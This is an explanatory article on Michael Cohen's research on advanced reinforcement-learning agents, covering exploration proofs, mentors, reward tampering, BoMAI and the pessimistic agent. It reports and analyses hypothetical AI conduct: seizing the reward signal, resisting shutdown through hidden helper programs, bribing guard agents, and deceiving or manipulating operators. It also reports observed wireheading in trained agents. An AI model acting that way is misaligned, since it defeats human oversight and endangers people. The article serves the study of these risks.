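# Michael K. Cohen's work on the safety of advanced artificial agents

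## Cohen's career and the idealized agents he studies

Michael K. Cohen is a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. He works mostly by mathematical proof. His best-known claim is about future programs that learn how the world works, plan far ahead and pick their actions to score well on some signal. Cohen argues that, under several assumptions, a sufficiently capable program of this kind would take control of the signal itself and then compete with people for energy and other resources to keep that control. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's profile page *Michael Cohen*, he wrote that such tampering "would likely lead to the extinction of biological life". In most of his research, according to the biography on LawZero's page *Michael Cohen*, he looks for agents that break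 one of the assumptions.

Cohen did his early work at the Australian National University, where he wrote with Marcus Hutter. Much of his later work draws on Hutter's theory of idealized agents. He then took a DPhil, Oxford's doctorate, in engineering science, supervised by Michael Osborne, and continued to write with Hutter. The University of Oxford's article *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* names Osborne as the professor Cohen was studying with. Cohen next went to Berkeley as a postdoc under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's page *Our People* still listed him as a research fellow in September 2026.

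Cohen is also linked to LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He co-authored *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which argues for an AI that forecasts events without having a stake in them. The paper and LawZero's page about him both list his affiliation as Berkeley, so he appears to be a collaborator rather than a member of staff.

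### Reinforcement learning, world-models and AIXI

Nearly all of Cohen's results concern reinforcement learning (RL) agents. He described the set-up in the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent is a program that outputs actions and receives observations and a number called the reward. It learns how its past actions and observations lead to future reward, and selects actions to get as much of it as possible. Programmers can give a chess agent the rules of the game, but nobody has the rules of the real world, so an agent acting there has to work them out as it goes.

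The agent's guesses about the rules are world-models, which are hypotheses that give the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. Suppose an agent has two buttons. The green one always gives a reward of 0.6. The red one sometimes lights a lamp, and gives a reward of 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't. The agent has two world-models of the red button and starts with a weight, or prior, of 50% on each. Under model A the lamp lights with probability 0.8, and under model B with probability 0.2.

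The agent presses red and the lamp lights. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior by the probability the model gave this outcome, which yields 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. Rescaling these to add up to one gives the new weights, called posteriors, of 80% for A and 20% for B.

The agent predicts by averaging over its models, so the new weights change what it does. Before the press, the average chance of a lit lamp was 50%, which made red worth 0.5, less than green. Now the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so red is worth more than green. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have pressed green forever and never learned about red. Cohen's first results are about this tension between exploiting (taking what looks best) and exploring (trying something else to learn more).

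AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, does the same thing on the largest possible scale. It starts with every world-model that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. A model that takes ten bits to write down has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves it. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, counting distant rewards for less than near ones. No computer can run it, but researchers have built cruder versions that run. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, defend it as a model of advanced AI, arguing that large neural networks also favour simple explanations.

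Cohen studies agents that nobody can build because, he argues, "future AI" is too vague to prove anything about, while theorems can be proved about a defined algorithm, even one that needs unlimited computing power. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) admit that their safe design is nowhere near practical, but they hope it will guide practical designs later, as AIXI guided its approximations. The weakness of this approach is that a theorem about AIXI applies to a trained neural network only if the network resembles AIXI in whatever respect the proof relies on, and showing that takes a separate argument, probably an empirical one. Ebtekar and Cohen also call for experiments, but they insist that only theory can predict whether a good experimental result will generalize.

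### The inquisitive agent

One natural standard for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment is that it should eventually do as well as an agent that knew everything. An agent's value at a given moment is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value attainable from its present position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version only requires the average gap over the agent's lifetime to shrink to zero, which allows occasional bad stretches.

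Tor Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard. The question remained open for agents that sometimes act at random until Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed one that meets it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Randomness helps because an agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability goes to zero, but the agent still explores infinitely many times.

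They called their agent the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. When it exploits, it maximizes expected reward under its current weights, as AIXI does. When it explores, it follows the course of action it expects to learn the most from. It measures learning by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old, which is the sum, over all world-models, of the new weight times the logarithm of the new weight divided by the old. In the lamp example, the move from 50–50 to 80–20 is a gain of 0.28 bits. The expected gain from a second press is smaller, about 0.18 bits, because there is less left to learn.

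Some facts can be discovered only through a long sequence of steps, so Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. At each step, its probability of following a given expedition is proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a cap that is lower for longer expeditions. Inq chooses again at every step, so it completes a ten-step expedition only if it happens to choose that expedition ten times in a row. An agent that committed itself to finishing long expeditions would keep sharply reducing its own value, and the guarantee would fail.

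Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it can only gain a finite amount of information. If the probability of exploring stayed above some fixed level, the agent would in expectation gain an infinite amount, so that probability must go to zero. The probability depends on how much Inq would learn from the most informative expedition, so that amount must go to zero too. By then Inq's predictions about every course of action are close to the truth, and maximizing expected reward under accurate predictions is optimal. The proof also requires a bounded horizon, which means that the agent must not become ever more farsighted as time passes. Cohen and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that any agent would need this condition.

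Inq, like AIXI, is incomputable, so Cohen and his coauthors tested a cut-down version in grid-worlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves from cell to cell looking for a source of reward. On a 10 by 10 board, it did about as well as two weakly optimal agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 by 20 board, it again did about as well as BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. The boards had no traps. This matters because, as Cohen and his coauthors note, an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets zero reward ever after still counts as strongly asymptotically optimal, since it can no longer do any better.

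### Why the guarantee is dangerous

A year later, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) developed that remark in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that, under one assumption about its environment, an agent with this guarantee will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The problem doesn't arise in much of reinforcement learning theory, which assumes an ergodic environment, one in which the agent can get from any state to any other. That assumption makes every mistake reversible, which is not true of many mistakes in the real world.

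Under this assumption, called "No Heaven", the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment, so no course of action leads to permanently near-maximal reward. The agent can still have periods of maximal reward, even infinitely many. If an agent did secure near-maximal reward permanently, it could reasonably stop exploring, and the argument would not apply.

The central step is the "Try Everything" lemma. An agent might take a risky action, such as jumping off a ledge, exactly three times and never again, although it keeps returning to the ledge. Another environment could match the true one except that the fourth jump brings maximal reward forever. This environment is computable, and nothing the agent has seen is evidence against it. The guarantee requires the agent to approach optimal behaviour there too, but it fails to because it forgoes a jump worth the maximum every time it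 stands at the ledge. So no agent with the guarantee can stop at three jumps, or at any other number. The same holds for every computable course of action, of any finite length, from any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

An event is accessible if, in some recognizable situation that recurs forever, some computable plan would bring it about within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction and the probability is 1%, the agent will carry out the plan again and again. Its chance of having survived 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is under 1%, and in the limit the chance is zero. The agent can escape this only if its destruction becomes inaccessible, which is what "incapacitated" means here.

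An agent that had somehow made itself permanently safe would also count as incapacitated under this definition. Cohen and colleagues concede that the term does not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. They argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing every such means would be a huge loss of ability, just as a person with no access to anything dangerous would have access to very little. This is a plausible judgment about the world, but it is not part of the proof.

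Cohen and his coauthors also state the result too broadly. They present it as applying to any agent that acts, observes its reward and "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". AIXI, which they discuss themselves, excludes no computable environment, yet the result does not cover it, because AIXI lacks the guarantee and may stop exploring. They give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns even odds to the date never coming. Trying the second action on the first day has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it on day 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the date will ever come has dropped to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries the second action again.

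The authors find this reasonable, and one of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. But stopping also has a drawback. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever settling on the best actions. Whether AIXI avoids traps also depends on its prior, according to Ebtekar and Cohen.

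Cohen and colleagues found that Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent try everything, whether or not a heaven is attainable.

### Handing exploration to a mentor

An agent that cannot explore safely by itself needs something else to tell it which risks to take. The second half of the "Curiosity" paper introduces Mentee, an agent that exploits as Inq does but never explores on its own. When Mentee expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor is a human or some other policy that Mentee's designers trust. Mentee keeps weights over possible mentors as well as possible environments, so what it expects to learn includes how the mentor behaves.

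Cohen and colleagues proved two results about Mentee, assuming a bounded horizon. The probability that it defers to its mentor goes to zero, by the same budget argument as for Inq. In the limit, its value is also at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position, and may be higher. Either result would be trivial alone, since an agent could match its mentor by always deferring, or avoid using the mentor's time by never deferring.

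This standard is much lower than optimality. If the mentor never tries the red button, Mentee may never learn what the button does. In exchange, the mentor does not have to be an expert. It also does not have to recognize danger, whereas a human overseer who vetoes bad actions does. The mentor only has to not do the dangerous thing, perhaps because the thing is too complicated or strange to occur to it.

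In a test on a 10 by 10 grid, this time with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever, the mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison was uneven because only Mentee had access to the mentor, but it shows that a mentor with little skill beyond avoiding traps can be enough for Mentee to do well.

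Cohen has kept using mentors in his designs ever since. A human mentor does the exploring for BoMAI, the boxed agent he designed with colleagues, and the pessimistic agent he designed with Hutter also asks a mentor for help. In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen still started from the same result, that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. However, a mentor makes only the exploring safe. Mentee spends most of its time exploiting what it has learned, and while doing so it can still generalize badly and fall into a trap.

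## The argument that advanced agents would take control of their reward

A mentor can keep an agent from exploring dangerously, but the agent must still work out what its reward depends on, and it may reach an answer that its designers did not intend. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably reach such an answer, with fatal results for people. Their case is an argument from six assumptions rather than a theorem, and four of the assumptions contain the word "likely" or "probably".

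### The magic box

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. In reality, nobody can measure how good the world is, and an agent rewarded for a substitute such as GDP would have the wrong goal. The thought experiment assumes that the box is perfectly accurate, so anything that goes wrong must have another cause.

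On the podcast Hear This Idea, the hosts asked Cohen why one couldn't simply tell the agent to make the world better. He answered that he had seen no convincing way to turn that instruction into a program for choosing actions, though he did not call it impossible. Until someone finds a way, some physical process has to carry information about the goal to the agent.

The agent looks for world-models that explain its past rewards, and at least two do so perfectly. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same reward at every step. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

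The agent could distinguish the distal and proximal hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, because the program passes on whatever the camera sees, and this refutes the distal hypothesis. No test could favor the distal hypothesis over the proximal one, since the reward is by construction the number that reaches the agent. The same holds for other proximal hypotheses, such as one on which reward tracks the signal in a wire behind the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that if people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

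Designers might try to prevent this by showing the agent such pieces of paper during training and marking those rewards as invalid, say with a button. Cohen replies that the agent could keep the proximal hypothesis with a small change, taking reward to be what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. But he thought it was worth studying whether enough complications of this kind could make an agent dismiss the proximal hypothesis from the start.

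Once the agent accepts the proximal hypothesis, its best plan is to keep a 1 in view of the camera at every future step. It can easily put up the paper, but keeping it there is harder because people would take it down or switch the agent off, and a comet might hit the camera. If the agent can raise its chance of a million years of maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it will, because its objective doesn't penalize energy use. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Conversation that this would put people in competition with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth", and people need some of that energy to grow food.

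Overwriting the memory cell that holds the reward seems to be an easier way to cheat. Cohen replied that this would work only until someone reset the computer, so the agent would also have to secure its surroundings.

Agents that infer their goals from human behaviour face the same ambiguity. The actions they observe are consistent with people pursuing good outcomes, but also with people trying to get human-like actions recorded on the machine.

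### The six assumptions

Cohen restated and defended the assumptions later in 2022, in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. It will therefore think of the proximal hypothesis, as people have.
2. An advanced agent is likely to weigh the costs and benefits of learning rationally. It will run a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
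3. It is not likely to have a large prior bias against the proximal hypothesis. With such a bias, it would never bother to check.
4. Testing costs little under either hypothesis. This is what makes the test worthwhile.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions. So there is probably some way to secure the reward against human interference.
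6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win. Here the game is control of energy and infrastructure, and people are the weaker player.

An invented example shows how the first four work together. An agent has 1,000 steps left and would earn a reward of 0.6 a step from ordinary work, or 600 in all. It can instead use one step for a test, which earns 1 if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. If the hypothesis is true, the agent keeps intervening and earns 1 a step, for a total of 1,000. If it is false, the agent returns to work and finishes with 599.4. At 50% credence in the proximal hypothesis, testing yields about 800 on average. At 1% it yields about 603, which is still more than 600. Testing has a higher expected total than ordinary work at any credence above about 0.15%.

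The example assumes that the test loses little reward, many steps remain and the intervention succeeds. If the test took 100 steps and earned nothing, an agent with 1% credence would expect about 544 from testing, less than the 600 from working, so it would keep working. If only 10 steps remained, even the one-step test would be worthwhile only at a credence above 13%. And if people noticed the test and switched the agent off, it would earn at most 1 instead of 600.

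Cohen grants that the assumption about bias depends on the agent's situation. For a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth with a memory cell that records wins. But he expects most economically useful agents to need a detailed model of the real world, including cameras and computers, and adding a proximal hypothesis to such a model adds little complexity. Agents confined to toy worlds can also do useful work, such as searching for faster ways to multiply matrices, but somebody has to identify which toy problems matter. Cohen thinks a very advanced agent would do this better than its operators, who would then have little reason to confine it.

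The assumption that tests are cheap has a gap, which Cohen admits in the essay. An agent that has stopped seeing its rewards, and knows it, cannot test anything. If it gave weight to both hypotheses, it would pursue both at once, guarding a piece of paper with a 1 on it while also trying to raise the number on the box, which by stipulation means improving the world. The argument therefore also needs to assume that a test is possible. Cohen excuses the omission "on a technicality", since one can call an impossible test infinitely expensive. The added assumption matters for the design of agents because it is another place where the argument can fail. Cohen's own designs target other assumptions. His pessimistic agent is meant to break the one about rational learning, and his boxed agent the one about what is possible.

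Cohen does not expect an advanced agent to do anything conspicuous before it can win, which could leave people unable to stop it in time. It might quietly start a helper program, so that switching off the original would no longer help. He also thinks it would be futile to use somewhat superhuman agents to guard a far more advanced one. The advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for the guards too, and by the first four assumptions they would have no reason to refuse. Adding more agents of the same kind is therefore not an easy way around the assumptions about capability, though those assumptions remain uncertain. Cohen applies them only to an AI able to take over the world, and he does not expect merely human-level systems to be able to do so.

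### Earlier work on wireheading

Researchers had worried about this for years and called it wireheading, after experiments on animals with wires implanted in their brains. Hibbard (2014) recounts in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that rats that could stimulate their own reward centres chose to do so instead of eating, to the point of starvation.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave a version for artificial agents. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that an agent can use to alter its observations, including its reward. Hibbard set out their reasoning in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r, which is less than 1, be the average reward it can expect without the box. If the agent uses the box, its expected reward per step is at least p, because the box gives a reward of 1 per step if it exists. If the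 agent doesn't use it, its expected reward is at most rp + (1 − p). If r is 0.6, using the box is the better choice once p exceeds about 71%, and the agent can raise p towards 1 by exploring.

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner already aims at the number it receives, so it only has to find the delusion box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne start with an agent that does not know whether reward tracks the world or the signal (the "proximal" hypothesis), and they explain why it would test this and what it would find. Cohen agrees with critics that past discussions were wrong to assume an agent would consider only proximal hypotheses. The 2022 paper also extends the argument to agents that learn their goals without a reward, and discusses the resulting competition for energy.

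Hutter had also worked on the problem with Tom Everitt and other colleagues. Their paper *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* studies when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with the information fed into it. In an example from the 2019 version, an agent has to learn whether its designers want rocks or diamonds collected, and discovers that it gets more reward by rewriting its reward function and blocking any correction.

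Cohen thinks tampering with the reward function is a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a world-model. If the designers give the agent a known function, the agent has no need to model it, so the agent never considers that its actions could alter the function. He rejects Everitt and colleagues' solution to tampering with the function's inputs because it requires the agent to already know how its environment works, which it wouldn't in the real world. The main problem is therefore that the agent could tamper with the camera, or whatever else supplies those inputs.

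### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, denies that training on reward generally produces an agent that seeks reward. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he describes reward as a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. The trained network doesn't have to represent that number or pursue it. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea compared this to breeding from the best of ten dogs at some task. Later generations do the task well without learning that anyone selected them. An agent whose training strengthened a habit of tidying might understand what the reward button does and still leave it alone, because pressing it wouldn't tidy anything.

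Cohen replies by considering tasks the agent has never seen, such as a series of new video games with 50 tries at each. To do well, the agent has to use the early tries to learn what brings reward and the later ones to get as much of it as possible. It must therefore model where reward comes from and act on that model. Once it finds that this strategy works in new games, it should at least consider using it elsewhere, and Cohen expects the strategy to work there too. He doubts that any agent could be far better than people at collecting reward in general without trying to.

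Cohen accepts that a narrow agent could do this. He thinks "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes only from winning" describe the same program. In these terms, Turner's tidying agent has an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis. Cohen thinks a very advanced agent is unlikely to have such a bias, because an agent that dismisses reasonable hypotheses without evidence will be less competent.

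The argument loses some of its force in this translation. A dogmatic agent performs worse because it makes wrong predictions. The tidying agent may predict correctly that covering the camera would raise the number, and have no use for a higher number. Its indifference doesn't make its predictions worse, so the argument about dogmatism doesn't apply to it. The video-game argument is stronger, because there the agent must treat something it observes as evidence about its goal, and it could tamper with what it observes. An assistant that takes the words "perfect, that's great" as its sign of success might interfere with its own microphone. Still, an agent can pursue a score when a task calls for it without giving up every other task for the score, and the argument does not show that training would produce an agent that gives them up.

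The two sides also disagree about human brains, which learn partly from reward signals, although most people do not make those signals their main goal. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners. For example, they feel attracted to others before any romantic experience could have rewarded them for it. Turner and his co-author Quintin Pope had argued that the genome could hardly locate a learned concept such as death in the brain and attach a fear to it. Cohen admits that this seems hard, but says that genes plainly manage it for sexual attraction. He suspects that people also have instincts against easy reward, which would explain why chewing food and spitting it out seems disgusting and pointless.

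Innate drives do weaken the comparison with people, but Cohen goes too far in saying that his opponents treat the brain as only a reinforcement learner. Their account also includes learning by prediction and an inborn reward system. His point about innate drives can also be used against his own argument. If people resist wireheading because some of their goals did not come from reward, language models might too, since they learn to imitate human text before any training on reward.

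Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people aim at that directly. Cohen says this is because evolution is slow and relies on what has actually happened. Sperm banks are too recent for people to have evolved to exploit them, whereas an algorithm with a world-model could have trained its agent on imagined sperm banks in advance. This is a good answer for algorithms that use a world-model in this way, but Turner wrote mainly about algorithms that do not, and he grants that AIXI would seek reward. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that a broad range of algorithms do optimize for reward.

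Cohen's argument is therefore strongest for agents like AIXI, which keep inferring their goal from a signal and planning around it. For trained networks the question is empirical, and some evidence favours his view. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that language models already know about reward when training on it begins, and that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought. He still did not expect it to arise spontaneously. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, an algorithm of the kind Turner had in mind, wireheaded in both test tasks even though solving the task was the better option.

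### The 39% estimate and the press coverage

Cohen wrote his essay for a prize offered by the philanthropic Future Fund. He took the question to be how likely AI is ever to cause an existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. He listed every route to survival he could see and gave each a probability he considered optimistic.

| Route to survival | Credence |
|---|---|
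| Governments ban the dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group or a few stop everyone else, using conventional weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| One group or a few stop everyone else, using a very advanced AI that breaks one of the assumptions | 13% |
| Fewer than ten developers are ever careless, even without a law | 3% |
| Many are careless, but at least one assumption fails for every agent they build | 10% |

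These credences add up to 61%, which is the highest chance of survival they allow, because adding them assumes that the routes never overlap. That leaves a risk of at least 39%. Cohen warns that the figures are not his real credences. He also leaves out other ways advanced AI might kill people, such as through an agent that seeks power because its training went wrong.

The sum gives a lower bound on the risk only if the reader agrees that every entry is generous, and the last entry is the most doubtful. Cohen addresses Turner's objection under the first assumption, and gives only a 10% chance that this assumption fails for even one in twenty of the carelessly built agents. A reader who finds Turner half convincing would put that chance much higher. The other four routes already total 51%, so raising the last from 10% to 49% would bring the sum to 100% and the lower bound to zero. However,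 the last route requires an assumption to fail for every such agent, and one exception could be enough for a catastrophe.

The paper drew alarmed headlines, including BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy Mankind*, although Cohen had set no date and thought such agents might be 80 years away. Other outlets stressed the link to DeepMind, including IFLScience in *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible*. Hutter was a senior researcher at DeepMind, and the paper listed it as one of his affiliations. DeepMind denied any part in the work and called the listing an error, Vice reported in *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*.

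## Proofs about agents designed to be safe

Cohen and his co-authors have designed three agents to which the argument about reward is intended not to apply: a boxed agent, a pessimistic agent and an imitator. They have proved theorems about each.

### BoMAI, the boxed agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). They presented the paper at the AAAI conference in 2020 and published an extended version in 2021. BoMAI targets the assumption that a capable agent can probably find some way to secure its reward.

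The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give no reward. BoMAI picks its actions only for the reward of the current episode. A plan to seize power outside the room cannot increase that reward, because the plan cannot start until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over.

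The room has to block every signal, so Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outside. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. They think a large company could afford to build such a room.

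Like Mentee, BoMAI leaves exploring to a mentor, here a second person who takes over for whole episodes. The chance of such an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues proved that the squares of these chances have a finite expected sum, so the chances shrink to zero. The mentor could still take over infinitely often, because the theorem allows a chance of 1/i in episode i.

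In their human-level theorem, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward in an episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any chosen margin. BoMAI plans with its single most probable world-model, which in the limit correctly predicts the results of both the mentor's behaviour and BoMAI's own. BoMAI picks the plan that this model rates highest, so it does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among BoMAI's hypotheses. To satisfy this assumption, BoMAI has to consider so many models of the entire world that nobody could run it. They expect BoMAI to far surpass people, for instance by proposing cancer research that its mentor could not, but they have not proved this.

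The remaining gap is that someone could change a reward in the computer's memory after the operator types it. BoMAI might conclude that its reward is whatever number the memory ends up holding. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changes the number. As with the magic box, this hypothesis and the intended one fit the evidence equally well while nobody tampers, so only the prior can favor the intended one.

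In BoMAI's prior, each world-model is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells during one. Each of those cells multiplies the program's weight by a number β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, 20 extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. A model in which the typed number is the reward can leave the outside world frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. A model in which later tampering sets the reward must compute what the operator will do outside before outputting the reward, which should take more cells.

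Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the episode's actions cause. An agent that plans with a benign model is unambitious. Their eventual-benignity theorem shows that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI's chosen model is benign in every episode after some point.

The proof rests on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes accurate and, if β is small enough, probably also ends up using no more memory than the true model. For example, if all the models needing more memory start with a combined weight one millionth that of the true model, the chance that any of them is chosen infinitely often is at most one in a million. By the assumption,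 a sufficiently accurate model that uses no more memory than the true model must be benign.

The evidence for this assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues took ten environments from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each, they looked for the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard. They compared the width of its widest hidden layer with the number of dimensions in the environment's state. Width generally rose with dimension, from 20 units for a two-dimensional task to 400 and 1,600 for two versions of a 24-dimensional walking task. The fourfold gap between those two versions suggests that width also depends on difficulty. The networks were built to choose good actions, which an agent can do without an accurate model of its environment. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to settle the matter. They suggest comparing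 an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would test the assumption more directly.

The guarantee also does not show that any particular episode is safe. Cohen and colleagues offer an argument, which they admit is hand-waving, that BoMAI would be safe earlier. They expect it to learn soon that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

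### The forum debate on BoMAI

Cohen posted a draft online in 2019 under the title *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and offered cash prizes for good comments. The largest, $120, went to the computer engineer Wei Dai, who worried that BoMAI's most probable world-model might simulate a universe in which intelligent aliens evolve. The aliens could predict BoMAI's observations accurately until it relied on them, then feed it a false prediction that served their own ends.

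Cohen replied that a program that predicts well and later betrays BoMAI should be longer than one that only predicts well. His critics answered that a simple universe may take very little code to describe, and that its inhabitants could discover prediction methods that would take far more code to specify directly. Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate under the draft's prior at perhaps one in five, which he considered very high.

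Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, won $90 for finding a related flaw. The draft penalized slow world-models but did not count the time spent generating a model's description. A model could do most of its computing at that stage and avoid the penalty. Cohen revised the prior, and by 2020 he had replaced it with the penalty on memory. That penalizes simulating a civilization during an episode, but not between episodes.

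One commenter pointed out that the theorem allows the aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times. Each false prediction lowers their model's weight, so they must eventually stop, but only if people survive long enough to keep running episodes. Cohen conceded that the draft had not mentioned this assumption. The assumption seems to me the most serious limitation of the result, since a single bad episode could cause a catastrophe.

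The same commenter's point makes it unclear why BoMAI needs a special prior. If BoMAI tried to tamper and failed, it would give the tampering hypothesis less weight, so it could make that mistake only finitely many times. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that the agent learns not to tamper without ever having to try tampering.

Other comments were about what BoMAI could be used for. Wei Dai imagined asking it whether some symptoms called for emergency treatment. BoMAI would say no even if the right answer were yes, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the reward. Christiano objected more generally that BoMAI gives answers that look good to a person rather than good answers. Cohen accepted that it could only do tasks whose results the operator can judge on the spot. He proposed asking it for a research plan in one episode and for the best criticism of that plan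 in the next. He argued that a bad answer would not be fatal, so people could keep adjusting the set-up until it worked.

Wei Dai doubted that bad answers were so harmless. He argued that BoMAI, to get a high reward, might convince the operator of a persuasive but harmful worldview, which the operator would then spread outside. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely because BoMAI would not be aiming for it, and the two did not reach agreement. Cohen did agree with another critic that BoMAI's safety depends entirely on the room, writing that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure".

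### The pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) present a pessimistic agent that does not need to be kept in a sealed room. It is designed to be too cautious to run the test that would reveal how reward works, so the assumption about rational learning does not hold for it.

The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them in order, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β (unrelated to BoMAI's β). It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives it, and picks the plan with the highest score.

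Suppose an agent assigns 70% probability to the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees and 30% to the hypothesis that it is the number on the box. Covering the camera with a piece of paper would yield a reward of 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while ordinary work would yield 0.6 under both. An agent that maximizes expected reward covers the camera, since 0.7 is more than 0.6. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 considers both hypotheses and values covering the camera at 0, so it keeps working. With β = 0.6, it considers only the camera hypothesis and covers the camera. Cohen and Hutter offer this kind of reasoning about reward only as an informal motivation, and say they have not settled the matter.

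Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved the same two guarantees for this agent as for Mentee, that it matches the mentor's performance and that it asks the mentor less and less often.

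Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as a catastrophe that nobody knows how to define. The proof uses a world-model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If this model is in the agent's set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent must then do something else or ask the mentor.

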